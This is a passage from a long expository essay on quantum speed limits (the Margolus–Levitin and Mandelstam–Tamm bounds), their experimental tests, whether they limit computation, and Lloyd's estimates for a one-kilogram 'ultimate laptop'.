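to reach an orthogonal state, where E_max is the highest level that the system has any chance of occupying. The proof runs the evolution backwards. Reversed in time, the system makes the same journey in the same number of seconds, but its ladder of energy levels is upside down. The highest level takes the place of the ground state, and the Margolus–Levitin theorem applies to the distance from the top.

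Extra energy can therefore slow such a system down. Suppose its levels run from 0 to 1 joule. At an average energy of 0.5 joules, the limits from the bottom and the top both give a minimum time of h/(2 J). At 0.9 joules, the original theorem gives a minimum of h/(3.6 J), but the limit from the top raises it to h/(0.4 J), nine times as long.

The average energy always lies within half the energy range of either the lowest level, E₀, or the highest, E_max, so no state can become orthogonal in less than h/[2(E_max − E₀)]. This limit depends only on the state's range of energies. For the two levels of the cesium atom that define the second, it is 54 picoseconds, however the atom is prepared. Most quantum hardware stores information in a few chosen levels like these, so a device that exceeds this speed limit needs levels that are further apart, because putting more energy into the same levels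 cannot do it.

### Driven, open and noisy systems

The Margolus–Levitin theorem fails when something outside the system changes its Hamiltonian, as the example of the magnet in a turning field showed. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound still holds if the constant ΔE is replaced by its average over the whole run. Chau and Li (2025) give this general form in *Quantum Speed Limits For Open System Dynamics Based On A Representation-Basis-Dependent ℓ_w^p-Seminorm*.

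For a driven system with many levels, though, the minimum time given by the Mandelstam–Tamm bound can be far shorter than the time the system actually needs. *Demonstration of quantum brachistochrones between distant states of an atom* (2020) describes an experiment on transporting atoms as fast as possible without spoiling their quantum state. The starting and final states were too far apart for the problem to be reduced to two levels, the case in which the bound gives a meaningful minimum time.

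In 2013, three groups independently published different speed limits for open systems, which exchange energy or information with their surroundings. Deffner and Campbell describe one practical result, that an environment that retains some memory of the system's past can make the system evolve faster than a memoryless one can. An experiment with atoms and light in a cavity confirmed the effect. Chau and Li have since derived a further family of limits and applied it to cases such as an atom emitting light and logic gates in diamond, where it was stricter than the older limits in most of their comparisons. These limits depend on how strongly the drive or the environment acts on the system, so they do not translate into a fixed number of operations per joule.

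Noise makes the original bound harder to attain. Sönnerborn works out exactly which mixed states attain it. Each possible state in the mixture must itself flip at the maximum speed, and each needs its own pair of energy states, one lower and one upper, separate from those of the others. A single qubit has only one such pair, so it cannot attain the bound if there is any uncertainty about its state. Nor can any finite system in which noise gives every possible state some probability, however small.

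### Changes in a reading

Engineers usually observe an average reading, such as a magnetisation, instead of the full quantum state. Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, asks how fast a system with a given average energy can change such a reading. The answer is that the time t must satisfy

t × E ≥ 0.1725 ħ (Δ/σ)²

where Δ is the change in the average reading and σ is half the range of possible readings. Nasr also proves that no limit in simple proportion to Δ can hold for all systems.

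The square comes from geometry. Average energy limits how much overlap with its starting state a system can lose in a given time. The reading, however, can shift in proportion to the square root of that loss, so even a small loss can shift it noticeably. A change of one tenth of the full range can take as little as 0.44 per cent of the time for a complete swing, compared with 10 per cent under a proportional law.

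Digital memory gains little from this result. A reliable bit has to change completely, from a definite 0 to a definite 1, and for a complete change Nasr's exact formula reduces to the Margolus–Levitin bound, h/4E. The result matters more for devices that respond to slight changes, and Nasr suggests quantum clocks as the natural application.

### A single atom in a trap of light

Since these bounds follow from the basic equation of quantum mechanics, a clear violation would mean either that the equation is wrong, which nobody expects, or that the system was not isolated as the theorem requires. The experiments are more useful for showing how close real systems come to the limits and which limit constrains them.

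In *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits* (2021), Ness, Lam and colleagues tested both main bounds using cesium atoms in an optical lattice, a row of microscopic traps made by two opposing laser beams and spaced 433 nanometres apart. They averaged over about 20 atoms to collect data faster. The atoms were far enough apart that each evolved independently.

The experimenters first cooled the atoms and put them in one of the three lowest vibrational levels of their traps. A laser pulse as short as 45 nanoseconds then placed each atom in an equal superposition of two internal states. The traps for the two states were offset, so one part of the atom's wave began to slide down a slope while the other stayed at rest as a record of the starting state. After a chosen time, a second pulse made the two parts interfere.

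The team obtained all three quantities required for the test from the interference pattern, without needing to assume anything about the trap's higher energy levels. The pattern's contrast gave the overlap between the moving state and the starting one. Its initial rate of shift gave E, and the initial fall in contrast gave ΔE.

The experimenters recorded 34 combinations of starting level and displacement, and every result satisfied both bounds. In most cases, the Mandelstam–Tamm bound was the stricter one throughout. In a few, it was stricter at first and the Margolus–Levitin bound became stricter later. This crossover appeared only for atoms that started in the lowest level and moved a short way, such as 17 or 35 nanometres, and was absent at 69 nanometres.

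A small displacement leaves the atom mostly in its ground state, with a slight chance of being one level up. The average energy grows with the square of the displacement, but the energy spread grows only in proportion to it, so the spread exceeds the average for small displacements. A large displacement distributes the atom over many levels clustered around a high average, and the spread is then smaller than the average.

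In most of the data, the atoms came close to the Mandelstam–Tamm limit. By half of the minimum time h/4ΔE, a typical atom had moved about 95 per cent as far from its starting state as the limit permits. The cases with a crossover are less direct evidence for h/4E, because the atom moved only partly away from its starting state before returning. They test the version of the theorem for partial changes. The energies were also tiny. The spacing between the trap's energy levels is about 4×10⁻²⁹ joules, for which h/4E is roughly 4 microseconds.

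### Superconducting processors

*Quantum highway* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to many-particle states and to the limit based on the highest energy level. The researchers used a programmable processor made of superconducting qubits, which are small electrical circuits that behave like atoms. By changing one setting, they could choose which of the three limits was the strictest.

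In the simplest run, with the microwave drive off, a single qubit went from the plus state to the orthogonal minus state in about 40 nanoseconds, the minimum time under each of the three limits. With the drive on, the qubit stayed within the limits but never reached a state fully orthogonal to its starting one. The team then repeated the test with a three-level circuit, a chain of six qubits and a two-dimensional grid of nine. For the chain, they prepared an entangled superposition of two alternating patterns of 0s and 1s and varied the energy difference between neighbouring qubits. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound was the strictest at small differences, but at the largest difference the Margolus–Levitin bound became stricter after about 7 nanoseconds.

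Ishida and Hasegawa (2025), in *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, used the theorem to infer a minimum energy from a measured time. Users of a quantum computer in the cloud can time the programs they run, but the operator may not disclose the energies involved. If a gate turns some state into an orthogonal one in T seconds, its energy must be at least h/4T.

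Ishida and Hasegawa tried this on ibm_torino, one of IBM's superconducting machines. A gate lasts nanoseconds, but IBM reports job times in seconds. They therefore repeated the X gate, which flips a qubit, up to 500,000 times in a circuit and ran each circuit 1,000 times. With 100,000 gates per circuit, a gate time of 32 nanoseconds adds 3.2 seconds to the job. The slope of job time against the number of gates gave 32 nanoseconds per gate, the same as IBM's own calibration.

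| Fastest gate measured | Duration | Minimum energy, h/4T |
|---|---|---|
| One qubit (X or Y) | 32 ns | 5.2×10⁻²⁷ J |
| Two qubits (CZ) | 70 ns | 2.4×10⁻²⁷ J |
| Three qubits (iToffoli) | 500 ns | 3×10⁻²⁸ J |

The three-qubit figure is low because the machine builds that gate from a series of smaller ones. The Z gate took no measurable time because the machine performs it without sending a pulse. The gate changes only the sign of one entry in the qubit's state, and the machine does this by adjusting the phase of its reference frame.

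For comparison, published drive strengths for similar qubits imply energies of 3.3×10⁻²⁷ to 3.3×10⁻²⁶ joules during an X gate. Ishida and Hasegawa conclude that the processor's single-qubit gates run near the quantum speed limit. However, the energies agree only to within an order of magnitude, and the published drive strengths come from other experiments. The pulses also vary in time, so the Margolus–Levitin figure strictly applies to a constant Hamiltonian that would produce the same gate.

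The energy counted here is also only a small part of the machine's total. Ishida and Hasegawa describe the qubit in a rotating frame, a mathematical viewpoint that turns with the qubit's fast natural oscillation and so leaves out the energy of that oscillation. Zhu and colleagues do the same for their driven qubit. A typical superconducting qubit has an energy gap between its two levels of about 3×10⁻²⁴ joules, equivalent to a frequency of 5 billion cycles per second. That is some 600 times the minimum energy inferred for the X gate. The control signals need far more energy still, because the wiring weakens them about a millionfold between room temperature and the chip. Even these gates run far below the Margolus–Levitin rate for all the energy present.

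## Does the theorem limit computation?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a physical system can reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that is fully distinguishable from its starting state. Applying this limit to computing requires the further assumption that every operation takes the machine, or at least the gate that performs it, to an orthogonal state. If some useful operations need a smaller change, the theorem doesn't limit how many of them can be performed per second.

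Authors often leave this premise unstated. Ng, for example, moves from the theorem to a maximum speed of computation in one sentence. Deffner and Campbell do state the premise, and add that the formula applies if the operation connects two orthogonal states.

The premise matters because the same motion can count as one operation or as many. Physicists picture the states of a qubit as points on a sphere, with 0 and 1 at opposite poles. A qubit that turns from one pole to the other in h/4E seconds has performed one NOT. But a rotation of 0.18 degrees is also a valid quantum gate, so the same half-turn can be counted as a thousand operations, performed with the same energy in the same time. The larger count is meaningful only if a computation can use such small steps.

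### Lloyd's case for the premise

Lloyd starts from ordinary logic, in which NOT exchanges two orthogonal states, 0 and 1. A qubit can perform NOT at exactly the maximum rate.

NOT alone can't do much, though, and AND isn't reversible. It has two inputs and one output, so the output doesn't always determine the inputs, whereas the evolution of an isolated quantum system can always run backwards. Lloyd therefore uses the Toffoli gate, which has three input bits and three output bits. It flips the third bit if the first two are both 1, and otherwise changes nothing. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. If the first two bits are 1, the gate performs NOT on the third. If the second bit is 1 and the third is 0, the third becomes a copy of the first, which is FANOUT. Toffoli gates can therefore carry out any calculation on bits. Each gate flips at most one bit,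 which it can do as fast as a NOT gate with the same energy.

Adding up the maximum rates of all the gates gives 4E/h for the whole machine, but this assumes that the premise holds for each gate.

A Toffoli gate often leaves its target bit unchanged, and then it doesn't reach an orthogonal state. The engineer Michael Frank reports in *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* that Lloyd's answer, given in conversation, was that establishing that a bit should stay the same is computational work too. There is also a practical reason to count these cases, since a designer who doesn't know the inputs in advance has to give the gate enough time to flip the bit.

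The premise is plausible even for quantum circuits, where gates such as the Hadamard only partly change a single qubit. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, gives a rough estimate of how much such a gate changes the state of the whole machine in the middle of a quantum computation. The qubits are usually entangled by then, so they have no separate states of their own, and a partial change to one makes a large difference to the whole. With 20 qubits in a typical state, the machine's states before and after a Hadamard have an overlap of about 0.001.

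It is less obvious which energy belongs in the formula. For a NOT gate, Lloyd counts the energy of the interaction between the qubit and the field that flips it, and for a gate on several qubits, the energy of the interaction between them. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) likewise write that quantum computers reach the limit if E is the energy of the interactions that apply the gates. This is only part of the machine's total energy, a distinction that matters for Jordan's counterexample.

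### Energy as the rate of computing

In a 2005 paper, Frank argues that a physical system's energy *is* the rate at which it computes, not just a limit on that rate, provided that one measures computing in the right way.

Frank's measure uses the turning arrows from the proof of the theorem. He averages the angles through which the energy levels' arrows have turned, weighting each angle by the probability of its level, and calls the result the "effort" of the evolution. Effort grows at the rate E/ħ, so a system's average energy is, up to the constant ħ, the rate at which it exerts effort.

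He then defines the "difficulty" of an operation as the smallest effort that will perform it, for the starting state that requires the most. In units of energy multiplied by time, NOT and the Hadamard each have a difficulty of h/2. The square root of NOT, which gives NOT when performed twice, has a difficulty of h/4, and an eighth of a turn about the sphere's axis has a difficulty of h/8.

The figure of h/2 for NOT is consistent with the theorem's h/4 for a bit flip because the two figures assume different starting states. The theorem's fastest state is an equal superposition of two energy levels. NOT requires the most effort when it starts from the upper level alone, which has twice the average energy and so accumulates twice the effort in the same time.

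Frank's measure handles the thousand small rotations well, because their efforts add up to that of one NOT. But effort measures physical activity, and Frank chose the word because effort can be wasted. Most of a machine's energy goes into things like holding its structure together. Even an atom in a single excited level, which never detectably changes, has a steady rate of effort. Calling energy the rate of computing is therefore partly a definition, and it leaves open how much useful calculation a joule can support.

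Difficulty also does not add up as Lloyd's sum would suggest. Frank points out that a NOT controlled by a hundred other bits has the same difficulty as a plain NOT if engineers can build any interaction they like, although known ways of assembling it from small gates take many steps. Any reversible calculation, however long, likewise amounts to one quantum operation. No arrow has to turn through more than a full circle to perform it, so its difficulty never exceeds h.

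William Cottrell and Miguel Montero give an extreme case in *Complexity is Simple*, an evolution that takes a starting state to any chosen orthogonal state in a time h/4E, even if a circuit would need an astronomical number of gates to produce that state. But whoever builds the interaction must already know the final state. A serious counterexample has to find an answer that its builder doesn't know, using simple interactions that follow a program.

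### Jordan's counterexample

Jordan describes a machine that can run any circuit of G gates. Its Hamiltonian never changes, and each term in it involves at most four qubits. However large G is, the whole run takes roughly the minimum time the theorem allows for flipping a single bit with the same energy.

The machine is based on a design that Richard Feynman published in 1985. It has a row of clock qubits, called the clock register, alongside the qubits that hold the data. Exactly one clock qubit is 1 and the rest are 0, and the position of the 1 is the clock reading. Whenever the 1 hops to a neighbouring position, a gate acts on the data. A hop from position 6 to position 7 applies gate 7, and a hop back undoes it. So whenever the clock reads 7, the data are in the state that the first seven gates produce. The 1 moves along the row much like a free particle along a line, and the calculation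 advances or reverses with it, so nobody has to trigger the gates from outside.

If the 1 starts at one exact position, Lloyd's premise holds. Readings of 6 and 7, for example, are distinguishable, so every hop leads to an orthogonal state.

A quantum particle doesn't need an exact position, however. Jordan starts the clock in a wavepacket, a superposition spread over about G neighbouring positions and moving to the right. Shifting a broad wavepacket by one position hardly changes it. Suppose, for simplicity, that it covers 1,000 positions evenly. After a shift of one position, it still covers 999 of the original ones, so its overlap with the earlier state is 0.999. It becomes orthogonal to its starting state only after 1,000 shifts. The data don't reduce this overlap, because each clock reading always goes with the same data state.

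At the start of the run, a broad wavepacket would include positions at which some gates have already acted, so part of the work would be done in advance. At the end, it would include positions at which some gates have yet to act. Jordan solves both problems by adding G idle gates, which do nothing to the data, before the first real gate and another G after the last. The wavepacket starts inside the first idle stretch, where the data are certain to be the input, crosses the real gates, and finishes inside the last idle stretch, where the data are certain to be the output. The clock reading is still uncertain, but the output is the same for every possible reading.

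The padded row has 3G positions, and the wavepacket covers about G of them. As the wavepacket moves from one end to the other, it passes through only about three orthogonal states: one before the real gates, one among them and one after them. If the program has a million gates, the machine performs all of them while passing through those three states.

With interactions of a fixed strength, a machine running a program of G gates has an average energy proportional to 1/G² and a running time proportional to G². If the program has ten times as many gates, the machine has a hundredth of the energy and takes a hundred times as long. The product of energy and time, which determines how many orthogonal states the theorem allows, stays the same. The machine can therefore run ten times as many gates within the same small limit on orthogonal states.

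The wavepacket broadens as it travels, so the idle stretches have to be somewhat longer than G. In Jordan's worked example, each is 2G long, and there is at least an 88 per cent probability that the data have gone through every gate by the end of the run. Longer idle stretches raise this probability, and a user can read the clock to find out whether a particular run has finished.

A second version of the machine has a wavepacket that keeps its shape and performs gates at a steady rate. As the program gets longer, its energy spread shrinks but its average energy above the ground state does not. This version is therefore a counterexample to a computing limit based on the Mandelstam–Tamm bound, while the first version is the relevant one for Margolus–Levitin.

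Jordan gives the minimum time in the Margolus–Levitin theorem as h/2E, the figure for long sequences of orthogonal states, instead of h/4E. This factor-of-two error doesn't affect the argument, because the number of gates per orthogonal state still grows without limit as G increases.

### Why the gates stay in order

A second reason to expect that such a machine couldn't work was that a small energy spread, ΔE, makes the timing of events uncertain by roughly h/ΔE. If gates follow one another at shorter intervals than that, their order would seem to be uncertain too, and most calculations go wrong when their steps are reordered.

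In Jordan's machine, gate 7 could act at any time during a large part of the run, and so could gate 8. But the 1 can reach position 8 only by way of position 7, so the two times are correlated and the order of the gates is certain.

### What could restore a limit

Jordan claims that energy alone does not limit the speed of computation. He still thinks arbitrarily fast computers are unlikely, and he suggests several further assumptions that might imply a limit.

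If the interactions have a fixed strength, the first version of the machine performs fewer gates per second as the program gets longer. It exceeds the supposed limit only because its energy falls even faster. To gain speed at constant energy, an engineer would have to make the interactions a hundred times stronger for a program ten times as long. Jordan left open whether any machine could reach unlimited speed while its average energy, energy spread and interaction strength all stayed within fixed bounds.

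If E in Lloyd's limit stands for the energy of the interactions, Jordan's machines don't break the limit in any important way, because their gate rate never exceeds a fixed multiple of the interaction strength. But the Margolus–Levitin theorem uses a system's average energy, which is far smaller than the interaction energy in these machines, so a general limit based on interaction strength would need its own proof.

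Noise is another possible obstacle. Jordan did not know whether a machine with so little energy could be made fault-tolerant, meaning able to keep working despite disturbances and imperfect parts. This seems to me the most serious practical doubt about the design, because slight irregularities along the row could scatter or reflect such a slow wavepacket.

The clock also needs one qubit for every position, so a program with a trillion steps needs more than a trillion clock qubits. Jordan shows how to shrink the clock by using several 1s at once. With two 1s, about 1,400 qubits can represent a million positions, but each interaction then involves six qubits. He could lay out the full-size clock on a flat surface so that only nearby qubits interact, but he found no way to do this for the compressed one.

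Finally, two qubits can't interact in less time than a signal takes to travel between them. If they are 0.2 nanometres apart, roughly the distance between atoms in a solid, light takes about 7×10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between them. For two qubits at arbitrary places in a three-dimensional machine, this time grows with the cube root of the number of qubits. A maximum density of qubits and a maximum signal speed would therefore limit the gate rate, however much energy the machine had.

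### Counting with a single qubit

Jordan's machine simulates a circuit of gates. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, objects that such a simulation isn't a complete algorithm, so the comparison may be unfair. Sinitsyn also objects that correcting the simulation's errors might use up the energy it saves, and offers a much smaller example that solves a problem from beginning to end.

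A computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s. It has to count the 1s, divide the total by 100, and name a number, either 0 or 50, that is *not* the remainder. If the string contains 1,234 ones, the remainder is 34 and either answer is correct. If it contains 1,200, the remainder is 0 and the only correct answer is 50.

An ordinary computer would keep a running count and flip at least one bit of memory for every 1 that arrives. Sinitsyn uses a single qubit and turns it by 3.6 degrees for each 1. After 50 ones it has made half a turn and is in an orthogonal state, and after 100 it is back where it began. At the end, a measurement tests whether the qubit is in its starting state. If the remainder is 50, the test can't be positive, so a positive result rules out 50, and a negative result likewise rules out 0. For any other remainder, the measurement can give either result, and both answers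 are right.

Each step is a fiftieth of a full flip, so it takes a fiftieth of the time with a control field of the same strength. Unlike with Jordan's machines, this saving remains even if E is the energy of the interaction. The theorem still holds, because the qubit reaches an orthogonal state only once for every 50 ones. The limit on computing fails only if each small rotation counts as a full operation. There is a fair case for counting it as one, since an ordinary computer would need at least one flip for each.

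The trick has few uses because the qubit never holds a readable count, and few problems can be solved with such a vague answer. Small errors in the rotations also build up. For a string of 10,000 characters, each rotation has to be accurate to well within a hundredth of a radian (about half a degree). Sinitsyn suggests running three qubits side by side and taking a majority vote.

### Classical and quantum control

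A machine that satisfies Lloyd's premise may still be unable to reach the limit, because a control system has to apply the gates at the right moments. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) finds that the rate at which a machine can apply gates one after another grows at most with the square root of the power under classical control, but can grow in proportion to the power under quantum control. A hundred times the power then gives up to ten times the gate rate with classical control and up to a hundred times with quantum control. In Woods's simplest model, power means the machine's initial energy divided by a fixed running time, so the energy doesn't necessarily turn into heat.

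Woods illustrates the classical case with a frictionless puck that triggers a gate each time it moves its own length. Doubling the gate rate requires doubling the puck's speed, which takes four times the energy. A smaller or lighter puck would take less energy to speed up, but quantum mechanics limits how far engineers can shrink it.

The general proof treats the computer as a clock. Since the gates follow a schedule, someone who looked at the data mid-run could estimate the elapsed time, and faster gates would make the estimate more precise. Known limits on how precisely a quantum system can measure time therefore limit the gate rate. Woods calls a control state classical if its energy and timing are equally uncertain. A quantum control can be in a squeezed state, where its timing is more precise but its energy is less certain.

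Woods also proves that a machine with quantum control can run any program, including an ordinary classical one, at a speed that comes as close as desired to growing in proportion to power. This supports Lloyd's reading in one respect, because it shows that useful computation can scale in the same way as the maximum rate of passing through orthogonal states, which a system can reach without computing anything useful. In a version that runs indefinitely, the machine gives off heat in proportion to its power and keeps its advantage.

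These results describe how the gate rate grows at high power. They don't establish the power at which the quantum advantage begins, and Woods leaves the choice of hardware to future work. They also concern gates run in sequence. Ten identical processors with classical control still perform ten times as many operations as one for ten times the energy, so the square-root law mainly hinders attempts to make a single processor faster.

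### "Lloyd's bound" and black holes

Physicists have also applied the limit to black holes, under the name "Lloyd's bound". In some theories of quantum gravity, a black hole has an equivalent description as a quantum system without gravity. The space inside the black hole keeps growing long after that system has settled down by all the usual measures. The complexity of the system's state also keeps growing. This complexity is the smallest number of elementary gates that could produce the state from a simple starting state.

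In 2016 Adam Brown, Leonard Susskind and colleagues proposed that this complexity corresponds to the action, a standard quantity in physics, of a region of spacetime that includes the black hole's interior. They took Lloyd's limit of one gate per h/4E seconds as the maximum rate at which complexity can grow. The complexity of uncharged black holes grew at exactly this rate, partly because the researchers had chosen the proposal's one adjustable constant to give that result. For large black holes with nearly the greatest possible electric charge, complexity grew faster than the limit.

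One explanation was that such black holes can't be stable. That would fit the weak gravity conjecture that there are always light charged particles that allow them to decay. If the argument worked, a limit on computing speed would help decide which theories of gravity are possible.

Cottrell and Montero reject it because the premise fails. In a large black hole, complexity grows by one gate in far less time than the quantum state takes to change appreciably, so each gate leaves the state almost unchanged. Lloyd's derivation then doesn't apply, and a black hole that exceeds the limit breaks no known law. The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds for it. They also argue that we should expect gates with tiny effects here, because a count of large gates jumps erratically as the state changes, while the action varies smoothly.

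Cottrell and Montero's calculation assumes that the gates act one after another. If enough gates acted in parallel, each might have time to bring its own part of the system to an orthogonal state, and Cottrell and Montero don't exclude this. They also find that for small charged black holes on the edge of stability, the premise seems to hold and the limit still seems to fail, but their approximations are unreliable there. The black-hole argument is therefore unsupported, though nobody has shown that its conclusion is false.

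### Ordinary digital machines

Both Jordan's machine and Sinitsyn's qubit save energy by giving up readable intermediate results. Nobody could stop Jordan's machine halfway and find the data at a stage chosen in advance, or read the running count from Sinitsyn's qubit. In a conventional processor, by contrast, the next clock cycle depends on the bits being definite 0s and 1s at the end of the current one, so every bit that changes has moved to an orthogonal state.

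Cottrell and Montero accept Lloyd's reading for any classical computer that works in such steps, whether it applies one gate at a time or many at once. The limits of 4E/h bit flips and 2E/h new overall states per second therefore hold for digital machines, provided that E includes the energy of whatever drives the gates.

The limit applies to this way of computing, not to the problems themselves, because Jordan's machine could in principle run the same programs with less energy. An absolute limit on how much computation a joule allows would require at least one of the further assumptions about interactions, noise or space. Physicists still use the simpler version. A 2026 review by Conlon and colleagues, for example, presents Lloyd's sum over gates as a bound on operations per second. That bound is correct for a processor that stores each intermediate result as a definite bit.

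## The limits of a one-kilogram computer

In his 2000 paper, Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could run if it were limited only by the laws of physics. His "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, about the size of an ordinary laptop. It would perform 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2×10³¹ bits, and it would consist of radiation at nearly 600 million degrees.

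The calculation uses only a few constants of nature, so it applies to every technology, including those nobody has thought of yet. It sets upper limits but does not show that a machine could get near them.

### Speed

Einstein's formula gives the total energy of one kilogram:

E = mc² = 1 kg × (2.998×10⁸ m/s)² = 8.99×10¹⁶ J

The Margolus–Levitin theorem then gives the maximum rate:

4E/h = 4 × 8.99×10¹⁶ / 6.63×10⁻³⁴ = 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second

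This limit is on flips of individual bits, and it assumes that each operation takes some part of the machine to an orthogonal state. It doesn't depend on volume, so a one-kilogram computer has the same maximum speed whether it fills a litre or a thimble.

Johnson (2000), a journalist who interviewed Lloyd about the paper, compared this energy with three days' output from all the world's nuclear power plants. If the machine released it at once, the explosion would equal about 21 million tonnes of TNT.

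The bound concerns the energy that a machine holds. A litre of radiation inside perfect mirrors still has a mass of one kilogram, and if it made no errors, it would keep that mass throughout the calculation. Lloyd told Johnson that the machine would be "cannibalizing its own mass", which misleadingly makes the mass sound like fuel.

### Memory

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂N bits. Ten on-off switches, for example, have 1,024 possible settings and store ten bits. The entropy of a physical system is S = k ln W, where W is the number of states and k is Boltzmann's constant, so the system can store S/(k ln 2) bits. The largest entropy that a kilogram's worth of energy can have in one litre therefore determines the computer's maximum memory.

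Lloyd estimates this with a method that cosmologists use for the early universe. He treats the litre as a box of particles that can move in any direction and at any energy, and spreads the total energy over all these possibilities as randomly as he can. In the simplest version, the box contains only photons, the particles of light. A volume V of such radiation at temperature T has energy

E = π²V(kT)⁴ / 15ħ³c³

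With E = 8.99×10¹⁶ joules and V = 0.001 cubic metres, the temperature is 5.87×10⁸ kelvin. This is about 40 times as hot as the centre of the Sun, and the radiation pushes outwards with about a thousand times the pressure there. The entropy of radiation is

S = 4E/3T = 2.04×10⁸ joules per kelvin

and dividing by k ln 2, which is 9.57×10⁻²⁴, gives 2.13×10³¹ bits.

The true maximum is a little higher, because the box could also contain other light particles, such as neutrinos, but the correction is small. Entropy grows with the fourth root of the number of kinds of particle, so ten thousand times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold.

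Entropy is usually a measure of disorder, but here it measures the computer's memory by counting the states that the machine *could* be in. While the machine computes, it is in one exact state, set by the program, so its actual entropy is zero. An outsider who doesn't know the program would see only hot radiation, much as an encrypted file looks like random noise to anyone without the key. To keep the machine in this state, its operators would need complete control over every particle and perfect insulation from the surroundings. Lloyd assumes both, and says that such control would be hard to achieve.

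Jacob Bekenstein found a more general memory limit in 1981. Whatever a machine consists of, if it has energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, it can store at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

For one kilogram and a radius of 5 centimetres, the Bekenstein bound is about 1.3×10⁴² bits, or 60 billion times the figure for radiation. It is therefore far too high to constrain a computer of ordinary size. But it falls in proportion to the radius, so it matters for very compressed machines.

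### Why the machine must work in parallel

Dividing the operations among the bits gives each bit about 2.5×10¹⁹ operations per second, or one flip every 4×10⁻²⁰ seconds. Apart from a numerical factor, this rate is kT/ħ, so each bit can flip faster in a hotter machine, which has more energy per bit.

Light takes 3.3×10⁻¹⁰ seconds to travel 10 centimetres, the width of a litre cube. In that time, each bit can flip almost 10¹⁰ times. During a single flip, light travels only 12 picometres, about a tenth of the width of a small atom. The bits are about 4 picometres apart, so a signal can reach about 150 of them before the next flip, but not the rest of the machine.

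The ultimate laptop can therefore use its full speed only for problems that divide into a huge number of parts, each of which can run for a long time without data from distant parts. If every step of a calculation had to wait for a signal from the opposite side of the computer, it could perform only 3 billion steps per second, about the clock rate of an ordinary laptop.

A programmer could reduce this delay by keeping a serial calculation, whose steps must follow one another, inside a small region of the machine. Lloyd also suggests concentrating energy in that region so that its bits flip faster.

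The speed of light also limits how fast data can enter or leave the machine. In *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, a talk published by the online magazine Edge, Lloyd (2001) imagines moving the machine's entire contents out of its one-litre volume at the speed of light. That would transfer about 6×10⁴⁰ bits per second. Even at that rate, the machine performs nearly 10¹⁰ operations for every bit that can enter or leave.

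### Getting rid of errors

Any real computer makes errors. A machine can detect and correct them, but it must then either store or erase the information about what went wrong. If it erases that information, it must give off at least the amount of heat set by the Landauer limit.

Lloyd supposes that the ultimate laptop gets rid of its errors as thermal radiation at its own temperature. A surface at 5.87×10⁸ kelvin radiates 6.7×10²⁷ watts per square metre, and a litre cube has six faces totalling 0.06 square metres, so the laptop radiates about 4×10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. (The paper gives the area as 0.01 square metres, which is one face, but its wattage is right for all six.) Removing one bit takes kT ln 2, or 5.6×10⁻¹⁵ joules, so the machine can remove about 7×10⁴⁰ bits per second. Since it performs 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second, it can tolerate fewer than one error in about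 10¹⁰ operations.

Even with such a low error rate, the machine would radiate away energy equivalent to its mass in about 0.2 nanoseconds, less time than light takes to cross it. To keep it running, something would have to supply another kilogram's worth of energy every 0.2 nanoseconds, in an orderly form and without disturbing the calculation.

The power needed would fall in proportion to the error rate. To run on a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, the machine could make only about one error in 3×10²⁷ operations, and its walls would have to contain almost all of the radiation.

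A better cooling system would not help much, because the bits cannot leave the computer faster than light. Lloyd shows that this limits the tolerable error rate to roughly one error per bit in the time a signal takes to cross the machine. A machine that performs 10¹⁰ operations per bit in that time can tolerate about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Lloyd concludes that the computer would have to run more slowly than the theorem allows.

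### Could a ball of radiation compute?

To reach the calculated speed, the computer would have to use its energy for logic, and no one knows how to control matter at such energies. Designers of quantum computers keep their machines cold because low energies make precise control easier. Lloyd speculated to Johnson that the circuits might consist of electrons and their antimatter counterparts, positrons, and that these particles would signal to each other with gamma rays.

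Particle colliders already produce matter in which much of the energy is available to cause change. Lloyd considers a collision at Brookhaven National Laboratory between two atomic nuclei, each with about 100 protons and neutrons. The energy is high enough for an operation every 10⁻²⁹ seconds. The collision lasts about 10⁻²⁵ seconds and involves at least 10⁴ bits, allowing about 10⁴ operations, or one per bit. An experimenter could "program" the collision by choosing the nuclei's initial speeds and internal states, but it would compute only its own outcome.

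Lloyd argues that running arbitrary programs is less demanding than it sounds. Physicists have shown that many kinds of systems can do it, and almost any quantum system can if it has suitable interactions and someone can control them. Controlling them is the main difficulty for the ultimate laptop.

The calculation also assumes that the whole mass can turn into radiation. A kilogram of ordinary matter consists almost entirely of protons and neutrons, and in every process that physicists have observed, the number of such particles minus the number of their antiparticles stays the same. Lloyd sets this rule aside, partly because a black hole that forms and then evaporates would break it. Without antimatter, nuclear fusion could release less than 1 per cent of the mass's energy. If only that energy could be used for computation, the limit would fall below 5×10⁴⁸ operations per second.

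All of these figures depend on quantum mechanics being exactly right. Antony Valentini's *Subquantum Information and Computation* questions this assumption, arguing that quantum noise is not fundamental but a feature of the equilibrium the universe happens to be in now. Matter outside this equilibrium, if it existed, could allow exponentially fast computation, and limits based on ordinary quantum mechanics might not apply to it. No one has found any such matter, so the idea gives little reason to doubt Lloyd's numbers.

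### A kilogram of ordinary matter

Lloyd also considers a computer that stays solid. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and each could store one bit, for example in the direction of its spin. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons could allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. The total is 10⁴⁰ operations per second, about 50 billion times fewer than the ultimate laptop performs.

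The theorem helps to explain the rate of 10¹⁵ flips per second. A bit needs at least 1.7×10⁻¹⁹ joules to flip that fast, and Reilly and Lloyd give almost the same figure for the energy of a covalent bond, which holds atoms together in a molecule. Much faster gates would need enough energy to break the material's bonds. The total for all 10²⁵ bits is 1.7 million joules, roughly the food energy in 100 grams of sugar. The other 9×10¹⁶ joules remain as mass.

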